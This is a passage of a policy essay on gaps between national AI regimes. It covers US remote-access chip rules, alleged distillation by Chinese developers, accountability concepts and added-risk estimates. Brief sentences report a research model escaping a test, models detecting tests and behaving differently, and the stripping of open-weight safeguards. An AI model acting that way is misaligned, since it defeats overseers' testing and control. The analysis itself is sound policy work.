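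Renting fits Fleischer's definition of regulatory arbitrage better than any of the headquarters moves. The developer trains the same model on the same chips for the same customers, and only the owner of the chips changes. Under the bureau's published advice, renting was also generally lawful, unlike smuggling chips into China.

Accusations often mix acquiring chips with using another company's chips abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies. If Moonshot acquired servers without a licence, somebody probably broke the rules. If it only used another company's chips in Thailand, the 2009 advice suggests that nobody did. *Moonshot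 used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) presents the accusation as fact in its title, but reports that Kratsios published no evidence and that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

The evidence about other companies is also thin. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

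Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline accompanying The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Both figures concern sales, so they don't show how much computing power Chinese developers rented. BIS gave no figure for this when it announced its new rule.

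A well-funded company can afford to rent computing power. According to one index, renting an Nvidia B300 chip for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 some weeks later. At the lower price, renting 1,000 of these chips for 90 days would cost about $15.5 million.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

In the game that Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe, a government's last move is to extend its law to conduct abroad. The US government did this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

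Under one part of the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The text covers data centres anywhere that serve these companies, although Johnson describes the restriction as covering data centres *in* the embargoed countries.

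Export law generally treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The bureau reviews licence applications case by case.

A data centre can't avoid the rule by buying chips for other customers and later renting them to a Chinese developer, because the change of use requires a licence. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat because data centres need new chips every few years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier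 arrangements are contestable.

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, an older but still powerful chip, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip.

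If each of those 750 chips does 400 trillion useful operations a second, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would need about seven and a half months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, at the earlier estimate of 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and just over a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore still train a substantial model without its data centre needing a licence to serve it, but it would fall behind rivals with tens of thousands of chips.

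The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries to this list. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

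The table applies both parts to invented transactions. "None in practice" refers to the Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement, which was still law although the government never enforced it. The new rule repeals that requirement.

| Transaction | Licence before 19 November 2026 | Licence since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys 5,000 H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
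| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s and rents them to a Chinese developer | None in practice | Yes, because of both the customer and the country |
| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s for a Malaysian university | None in practice | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company sends 5,000 H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia for European customers | None in practice | No, if the exporter files reports |
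| The American company later rents those chips to a Chinese developer | None | Yes, because of the customer |
| A German company buys 500 H100s for a data centre in Germany and rents them to a Chinese developer | None in practice | No, because they are below the threshold |

### Ways around the rule

A developer could rent just under the threshold in several places. The rule partly addresses this by adding together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It would struggle to split its main training run this way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It could more easily use them for the model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning. Cursor's team ran such attempts in data centres on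 two continents.

Recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, are exempt because the bureau doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. But the same chips can train a language model. A Chinese company with a large shopping site could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them for something else at night, which the data centre's owner might find hard to detect. Mislabelling that use would be evasion, while designing a system that is partly a recommender and partly a general-purpose model would be closer to avoision.

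The rule also gives headquarters more importance than most AI laws do. A developer can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving its head office, but a Chinese developer that really moved its headquarters and ultimate parent to Singapore might no longer count as Chinese under this rule. It would still have to pass the checks on ownership and control, and exporters would need a licence to send chips to Singapore. Moving to a country outside the five would avoid the licence requirement, unless the commerce secretary added that country to the list.

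The rule also does not control the export of models trained in the data centre. It formally removes the Biden-era export classification for AI model weights, so a developer that finished training before the deadline can generally move the weights anywhere.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, perhaps programming problems with a request to explain each step. The developer discards bad answers, such as code that fails when run, and trains its own model on the rest. The new model learns to produce similar answers, including to questions that nobody asked the stronger model. The stronger model's weights never leave its developer's servers.

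Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $125,000. Training a model the size of Kimi K2.5 on these 5 billion tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP, which 750 H100s could do in about an hour. Training on 100 times as many answers would take the same chips only four days. Most of the cost of the ability is in training the original model, which another company has already paid for.

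Chip controls don't directly restrict distillation, because the stronger model runs on chips that its American developer lawfully owns and the copying itself needs few chips. Controls can still make it harder to train a model good enough to learn from the stronger model's answers.

Export law on technical information covers some of a model's answers, such as detailed instructions for making military equipment, but most worked examples in mathematics or programming aren't controlled. According to Wiley, the bureau has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server isn't an export if they can't download it or otherwise receive its code or controlled technology. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took a very different approach, but a company that can't check its users' nationality can't use nationality to find a distiller who is using somebody else's account.

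Market rules apply too late to prevent copying and don't measure the abilities it transfers. The EU's AI Act covers the new model when it reaches the European market, whether or not its developer copied abilities from a competitor's model. The Act's systemic-risk threshold doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a distilled model can be more capable than its own compute figure suggests. China's Interim Measures require training data to come from lawful sources, but only for developers that serve the mainland public. Chinese regulators also may not consider a breach of an American company's terms of service unlawful.

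This leaves most of the work of preventing distillation to the American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and can close accounts that send questions in suspicious patterns. But a distiller can open more accounts or go through resellers. Kratsios said that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

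The US government can also punish companies afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that sanctions on Chinese developers were possible. Sanctions could keep American investors away from a developer, although anyone could still download the models it had already published. Losing those investors would matter to Moonshot, which was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion.

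### How much distillation contributes

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks two months earlier, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

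The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common. Developers routinely train one of their own models on the outputs of another, as DeepSeek did with V3. Kratsios also accepts this practice and objects only to what he calls covert theft. The two sides therefore disagree about permission, and their dispute doesn't show how useful the copied answers were.

The most frequently cited case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released as an open-weight model in July. Moonshot ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the model approached the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. Distillation from Fable, which Kratsios alleges, could explain this, but so could better engineering.

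The other American allegation, that Moonshot secretly used GB300s in Thailand, offers a third explanation for its success. If it is true, Moonshot had more computing power than outsiders thought, and distillation explains less of that success. Both allegations may be true, but each weakens the case that the other was decisive.

The dates also limit how Moonshot could have copied Fable. Customers couldn't use Fable from 12 June until about the end of the month, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after access returned. Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers before the shutdown or during those two weeks. This is possible, since training on a set of answers can take hours or days, but it leaves little time for Fable to have shaped the long first stage of training.

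Better evidence comes from a delay at the Chinese developer Z.AI after American developers made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.AI had been relying on American models enough for the safeguards to disrupt its schedule.

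It could still make progress without them, though. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. This is the company's own claim, but it fits the view that distillation is one factor among several. If the safeguards keep working, 2027 should provide a better test, because Chinese models would fall steadily further behind if distillation had been the main reason for their progress.

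### Twice as long between models

In the same Reuters report in The Business Times, unnamed people who know about Moonshot's plans said the company usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need at least a year for each one if it can no longer use chips overseas. One of the people who discussed Z.AI said the new rule could also delay that company's next flagship model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

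If Moonshot's speed depended only on computing power, a doubled interval would mean that about half of its computing power is abroad. But some work, such as collecting data and designing the model, takes time however many chips a company has, so the share could be higher. The claim also assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas access, while the rule still allows smaller rentals and lets data centres apply for licences.

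The sources are anonymous, and the figure is a forecast made within days of the rule taking effect. Someone who wanted the bureau to soften the rule before the comment period ends might exaggerate the damage, and so might someone who wanted to show that the rule was working. But the claim is plausible because Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwell chips in July to train Kimi K4, a significantly larger model than K3, according to a report described in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

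An extra six months would be a long delay, because at the pace METR measured, the best models would be able to do tasks more than three times as long by the end of it. But a company that releases models half as often might make each one a bigger improvement, so we can't tell from the interval alone how far behind Moonshot would fall.

Chips rented abroad and answers copied from foreign models have probably helped Chinese developers build more capable models sooner. Nobody has published how much computing power they rented or how many answers they copied, so it isn't possible to say how much sooner.

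### Holding back a rival and supervising a model

The bureau says its restrictions will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Pursuing that aim doesn't require a government to learn anything about the models. Supervising models is a separate aim, and a government can do it without slowing anyone's training, for example by requiring cloud companies to keep records of large training runs.

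Two companies, one headquartered in Shanghai and the other in Texas, might each want to rent 5,000 chips in Johor to train a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The data centre serving the Shanghai company needs a licence because of where its customer is headquartered. The Texan company can use an American-owned data centre there, and the reports on the chips won't describe its model's abilities. Laws such as California's might apply to the Texan company if its model is large enough, but the November rule doesn't give officials in Malaysia or the United States a right to test either model.

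The bureau could use its case-by-case reviews to ask what a Chinese customer intends to train, and could attach conditions to a licence. That would bring the two aims closer together. But a customer that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, and officials cannot impose conditions without an application.

Restrictions may make supervision harder. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Thailand, the Thai government can inspect the building and question a local company, even if it has no rules about what customers train there. If the developer moves the work to a data centre in China, foreign officials can do neither. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in July that shutting China out only pushes it to develop its own technology. Huang had a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips, but Z.AI already has a data centre that runs only Chinese chips.

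Supporters of restrictions can reply that nobody has to supervise a model that hasn't been built. If Moonshot takes a year longer to build a model with dangerous abilities, governments have another year to prepare, and its open weights can't spread in the meantime. This argument is serious for anyone who doubts that Chinese regulators would stop such a release. But the benefit lasts only as long as the delay, and the restrictions do nothing about an equally capable model from a non-Chinese company.

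Blocking distillation has a similar limitation. Better protection would weaken or delay a model trained on Fable's answers, but it wouldn't show whether that model was safe. The model can learn Fable's abilities without the safeguards that government testers examined, so it needs its own tests.

### Grounds for complaint in Asia and Brazil

The rule puts cloud companies from the five added countries at a disadvantage. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without the new licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply to Washington for one, even to serve a local hospital. The risk that chips will be diverted to China may justify checking the Malaysian company's customers. It doesn't clearly justify an exemption that also helps American companies commercially, since a Chinese developer can try to deceive them too.

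Their governments also face pressure to enforce a policy they didn't make. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. A government that regards Chinese companies as ordinary customers could reasonably call this coercion. The United States replies that the chips depend on its technology and that nobody has to buy them, but a country that wants to develop AI has few good alternatives.

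The effects on business were visible within weeks. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia planned to put data centres on alert over companies on US blacklists. Malaysia's plan suggests some willingness to cooperate, but it could equally be a response to the threat of penalties.

*Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials, state media and policy commentators consider the scrutiny of Moonshot part of a wider American effort to contain China's rise in open-weight AI. The bureau's stated aim of limiting what Chinese companies can train partly supports this view. Its reason is that advanced models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. That concern could apply to models from any country, but the rule restricts customers according to where they are headquartered.

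The complaint about distillation also looks one-sided from Beijing. Moonshot publishes its weights, and Anysphere built a successful American product on them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models but forbid competitors to train models on the answers, although American developers have trained on other people's writing without permission. This helps explain why the Chinese government is unlikely to enforce the American companies' terms, though it doesn't excuse Moonshot if it used deception to get around terms it had accepted.

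## Missing accountability, divided accountability and added risk

The American chip rules may delay a dangerous model without making anyone answerable for it. The reverse is also possible, since officials can know everything about a model and still leave it just as dangerous. Accountability and risk therefore need separate definitions, and accountability can fail in two ways:

- Accountability is missing for a step in a model's chain when no authority can inspect it, restrict it or penalise anyone for it.
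- Accountability is divided when several parties each answer for a part of the chain and none answers for the whole.
- Added risk is the expected harm that exists because of a gap between regimes and would disappear if governments closed the gap.

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, summed over all possible harms. A 1% chance of €1 billion in damage, for example, counts as €10 million.

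### Four imaginary models

A retired teacher in a country with no AI law trains a small model to recognise birdsong and posts it online. Accountability is missing, because no official anywhere has the power to inspect the model, restrict it or penalise her. It isn't divided, because she did everything herself, and there is no added risk, because an inspection wouldn't have prevented any harm.

Another model helps people break into power stations. One company trained it, a second adapted it and a third sells it, each in a different country. All three have filed complete paperwork, and each country's regulator can fine its own company, so accountability is divided but not missing. Suppose the three governments have also shared their files and accepted the danger because they want the model for their own defence. If a single regulator with power over the whole chain would have done the same,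 none of the danger is added risk, even though the model is very dangerous.

A chemical company trains a model and lets it control the valves at its own plant. No AI rule requires anyone to test it first. After a leak, prosecutors can charge the company, and the neighbours can sue it for all the damage. Accountability is neither missing nor divided, but the lack of a rule still added risk if a compulsory test would have caught the fault.

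Finally, two developers might train identical models, one of which passes every test the EU requires while the other reaches users through a regulatory gap, without official review. If both are sold at the same price, removing the unsupervised model would hardly protect anyone, because its users could switch to the other. The two may not stay equally dangerous, though. If someone later discovers a serious flaw, officials can order the supervised developer to fix or withdraw its model, but nobody can order the other developer to do so.

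| Model | Accountability missing? | Accountability divided? | Added risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsong model that no official can reach | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous model that three informed governments accept | No | Yes | No |
| Untested model that runs a chemical plant | No | No | Yes |
| Unsupervised twin of a supervised model | Yes | No | Almost none until the two diverge |

### Many hands and learning machines

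The political theorist Dennis Thompson described something close to divided accountability in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and called it the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

Thompson doesn't think the problem excuses everyone. In a later paper, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he recommends describing the outcome more precisely. After an oil spill, for example, it may be possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well, even if no one person can be named as the cause of all the environmental damage. Likewise, the firm in Leeds may not be responsible for everything its customers do, but it is responsible for removing a model's refusals and selling the result untested.

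Courts often have to divide damages among several parties. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one company supplies training data, a second trains a model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. Proving how much each contributed is difficult under existing law. The paper points to the American vaccine-injury fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund can compensate victims of AI without deciding who was responsible.

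Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's operator responsible if the machine works as the manual says, and its manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. Matthias argued that this doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and an important meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the building's operator didn't tell the lift to do it. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

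This gap can appear in one building, with one manufacturer and one set of laws, so it doesn't depend on borders. It also isn't missing accountability as defined here, because a city inspector can order the owner to switch the lift off without blaming anyone, and a legislature can make the owner pay for accidents regardless of fault.

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, compare two failures that resemble missing and divided accountability. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome that none of them is responsible for. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different, equally likely place. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. When a hiring committee appoints a male theorist, for instance, one member may be responsible for the appointee being a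 theorist and another for the appointee being a man.

They prove that any procedure that rules out both missing and divided accountability must give one person the power to force every outcome. They accept some divided accountability because they reject such a dictator and don't want institutions that let culpable managers escape responsibility. For AI, this suggests that accountability will often remain divided even if governments ensure it is never missing.

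However, the theorem concerns the moral responsibility of individuals and doesn't bind legislators. They can make one company legally liable for a whole chain, whatever its share of the moral responsibility. The theorem also shows only that a void or fragmentation can occur under any such procedure, not how often this happens.

### How divided accountability can add risk

A model may be no more dangerous when three regulators each see a third of its supply chain than when one sees all of it, but divided accountability can add risk by keeping people from learning what they need to know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage. A supplier may keep the information confidential or not know about the risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact.

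Risks that arise when products interact are the hardest of these to deal with. Suppose one company makes a model that writes persuasive emails and another makes a tool that looks up who works where. Each tests its own product and finds little wrong. A third company connects them, and the combination can send every employee of a bank a convincing message that appears to come from their manager. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the makers of such tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act. The Act may therefore place no duties on the company that made the lookup tool.

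Dividing accountability also affects how much safety work each company does. According to Fast Company Middle East, a model's developer may do less if it knows that a company further down the supply chain has to meet a safety standard. The second company then does more, and the product may end up no safer. When something goes wrong, each company can plausibly blame another, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

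### The argument from gaps to harm

People who worry about gaps between regimes usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Some steps in the development and use of AI lie outside every regime.
2. Capable actors use those steps, by design or by accident.
3. They gain capability they would not otherwise have, or gain it sooner.
4. Oversight would have reduced the resulting harm.
5. The harm reaches other people.

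The argument needs all five premises. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If accountability is missing at the steps in question, the first three premises describe unaccountable capability accumulation, in which an actor's AI becomes more capable and no authority can do anything about it. The birdsong model shows that this alone isn't a reason for alarm.

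Some steps may fall outside every regime. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Japan, Singapore and India rely on evaluations that their governments conduct or publish, and do not require providers to evaluate their models. A sceptic can answer that ordinary law still applies, including tort law, under which victims can sue for compensation.

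Victims can sue only after the damage, and only if they can trace its cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. The premise that accountability is missing is therefore true of rules that let officials check a model beforehand, but it is much less often true that no authority could punish anyone afterwards.

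Leading developers seem unlikely to exploit the gaps by moving to countries with no AI rules, since they want customers in large markets. China has AI rules too, and Abiri notes that analysts there warn these may slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

The premise can hold without anyone fleeing, though. OpenAI's research model escaped from a test without the company moving anywhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also describes how a professional team could strip an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. According to the framework, well-resourced groups are the main concern for now, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune.

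An actor that uses a gap in the rules may gain nothing if it could have obtained the same ability elsewhere. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the path to causing harm to a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and a model matters to the extent that it adds missing ones. A professional burglar, for example, learns little from a guide to picking locks. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. The best counterargument is that getting an ability sooner can also do harm, because defenders have had less time to prepare. This is persuasive, but it applies only to harm done before the ability would have become available anyway.

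The fourth premise, that oversight would have helped, has the weakest evidence. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that current risk management works, partly because few companies report incidents. Tests miss dangers, and models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further and argues that regulation often moves harm to places where fewer people are watching, while companies get better at satisfying the rules without becoming safer. Paz bases this argument on complex systems theory and doesn't measure how often this happens.

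Oversight can reduce harm without working perfectly, and some measures seem to work. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from a model's training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later. Officials would need power over the training run to require this, because by the day of release the developer would have to start again. This supports early oversight more than oversight in general, and officials would still have to know what to ask for.

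The last premise matters because people may accept risks for themselves. If a trading firm lets an untested model lose the firm's own money, foreign governments have little reason to object. But Bengio and colleagues note that many AI harms fall on third parties, which gives companies too little incentive to prevent them. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image never agreed to that risk. Harm can also physically cross a boundary, as when xAI expanded its gas turbines from Memphis across the state line into Mississippi. *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that regulators there initially exempted the turbines from standard permits.

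### Measuring added risk

Added risk is a comparison between two possible futures:

added risk = expected harm with the gap − expected harm without it

Suppose a firm uses a gap in the rules to publish, on 1 January, a model that can break into the control systems of small water utilities. A supervised developer will publish a model with the same ability on 1 July, whatever happens to the first one. While either model is public, attackers cause expected damage of €4 million a month in total.

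If the gap stays open, the attacks cause 24 × 4 = €96 million of damage over two years. If governments close it, the attacks start in July and cause 18 × 4 = €72 million. The added risk is €24 million, or six months of damage. Closing the gap would therefore prevent only a quarter of the €96 million that a newspaper might reasonably attribute to the unsupervised model.

But damage may not stay constant. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that societies need to adapt to the risks of advanced AI and also try to limit what models can do. If utilities learn to protect themselves, the value of a delay depends on what prompts them to learn. The table assumes damage of €4 million a month before they adapt and €1 million a month afterwards.

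| Assumption | Two-year damage with the gap (€ million) | Without the gap (€ million) | Added risk (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities never adapt | 96 | 72 | 24 |
| Utilities adapt only after six months of attacks | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Without the gap, utilities use the extra six months to prepare | 42 | 18 | 24 |

Closing the gap mostly postpones the worst six months if utilities wait for attacks before they act, but prevents them if utilities act during the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people can see what bad actors will soon be able to do. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in April 2026 by giving only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders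 could get ahead.

Six months is plausible but may already be too high. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, citing work from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. In December, Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind on general benchmarks. With a three-month lead and constant damage, the added risk in the example falls to €12 million.

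The calculation also assumes that closing the gap works. If there is only a 50% chance that officials would notice the model and stop it, the expected benefit halves. On the other hand, an early start can cause lasting damage. An attacker who plants hidden access to a utility's computers in March can still use it in August, and wouldn't have had it without the gap. Closing the gap would therefore prevent some later damage too.

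### What the measure leaves out

If three firms release models with the same dangerous ability in the same week, each through a different gap, closing one gap prevents almost no harm because attackers can use the other two models. Closing all three might prevent a great deal. The measure is therefore misleading if governments apply it to one gap at a time.

Added risk is also a poor guide to blame. Each firm could say that if it hadn't published the model, someone else would have. Thompson rejects this excuse because all three firms could use it, and then nobody would be responsible for something that all of them did. He instead counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other sufficient causes been absent. By that test, all three firms are responsible for the damage, even though the added risk from each gap alone is close to zero.

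Small increases in risk also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each new model adds a seemingly acceptable 5% to the risk from existing models, the risk is about 2.7 times as high after 20 releases. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the only baseline, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a fixed level of tolerable risk and then comparing each increase with it.

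A government therefore needs figures for both the risk a gap adds and the total risk. The added risk is the difference in risk between a future with the gap and one without it, and it shows what closing the gap would achieve. The total shows whether the situation is acceptable. If a gap adds very little to a total that is already too high, closing it won't make the risk acceptable.

The measure also counts only harm. The unsupervised model might help the water utilities find weaknesses in their own systems. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models help in this way because defenders can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own computers. Closing the gap would take that benefit away for six months too.

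### The offshore analogy

In a June 2023 article for Lawfare, *Offshore*, former intelligence analyst Brian Nussbaum compared AI to offshore finance and warned of a coming "global archipelago of corrosive AI". To show how the very rich hide money, he described a trust in Liechtenstein that owns a company in Jersey, which controls others in the Cayman Islands. Those companies own a yacht registered in Panama and a flat in Miami, all for the benefit of one oligarch. Tax and law enforcement authorities in each place see only part of the arrangement.

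Nussbaum imagines a firm using the same structure to produce misinformation and sell it to a party in a neighbouring country's election. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends its profits to Guernsey. United Nations University illustrates the point with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast.

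The comparison has strengths, because money and software both cross borders almost instantly, are hard to seize abroad, and take cooperation between several countries to investigate. Nussbaum adds that shipowners already register vessels in countries with light rules, even though ships are large and easy to track. If governments struggle to regulate ships, they will probably find software harder. Nussbaum expects any collective effort against offshore AI to need cooperation and coercion, and admits that "it may not work very well".

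But AI development is harder to move offshore than money is to route through Jersey, because a developer still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff wherever it goes. Nussbaum acknowledged in 2023 that large companies with reputations to protect controlled the best systems, but he predicted that models would become smaller and spread to less careful organisations. The growth of open-weight models has largely confirmed his prediction.

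That growth also weakens his example. A firm that wants to write election propaganda today can download an open-weight model and run it in its own office, so it doesn't need a company in Bermuda. In his example, Ireland and Brazil could each regulate the business on their own territory, so accountability is mostly divided rather than missing. The offshore structure adds risk only if it lets the firm do something it couldn't do from home or makes the firm harder to catch. Hiding the owner probably does make the firm harder to catch, and the comparison with finance is strongest on this point.

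### The case for keeping different rules

Some people see differences between national rules as useful, partly because governments can learn from each other's experiments. In a few years, for example, it may be clear whether the EU's compute threshold works better than New York's combination of compute and revenue. Lancieri and colleagues also consider some fragmentation benign. But governments learn little from an experiment unless someone records the results, and incident reporting is still poor. When a lenient rule fails, it may also harm people in other countries who had no part in choosing it.

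Redundancy is a better argument for having several regulators. If three regulators examine a model independently and each has a 30% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A single world regulator of the same quality would miss it 30% of the time. The benefit disappears if all three rely on the same test report from the developer, because they will then tend to miss the same things. Redundancy also requires several regimes to cover the same step, so it supports overlapping rules but not leaving a step uncovered.

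Countries may also have good reasons to want different rules. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is too dangerous depends partly on how well a society can withstand the harm. A country with well-defended hospitals and power stations might safely admit a model that its neighbour should refuse. The developer of a closed model can follow both countries' decisions by serving one and blocking the other. With an open-weight model, the more permissive country's decision can expose its neighbour too, because people in the neighbouring country can download the same file.

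Different rules also raise compliance costs. In *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), law student Aryan Sharma argues that large companies can afford separate compliance teams, while mid-sized ones may have to give up some markets. Sharma considers perfect harmonisation impossible because governments have different priorities, and suggests that countries recognise each other's compliance checks where their requirements match. *Global Minds, Local Governance* similarly proposes that countries cooperate on core issues and remain free to adapt the rest.

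The two camps disagree more about models that could help someone attack a foreign power station than about lending decisions or chatbot labels, which a country can mostly regulate for its own residents. The case for letting each country choose its own rules for such models depends on whether it can keep the consequences within its borders.

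## What has been observed so far in AI

By late 2026, there were enough real cases to check the argument that gaps between national AI rules lead to harm. For each case, we can ask whether the chain of events crossed several countries, whether any step fell outside every regulatory regime, and whether a rule would have changed the outcome. The third question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different rule.

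### Chinese models inside American companies

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and published their findings on 20 November 2026. They examined, among other things, where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

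The committees chose the short-term rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, investigators requested documents, received briefings, and read the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records. They also consulted AI developers, security executives and academics, and received classified briefings.

*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take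 six months.

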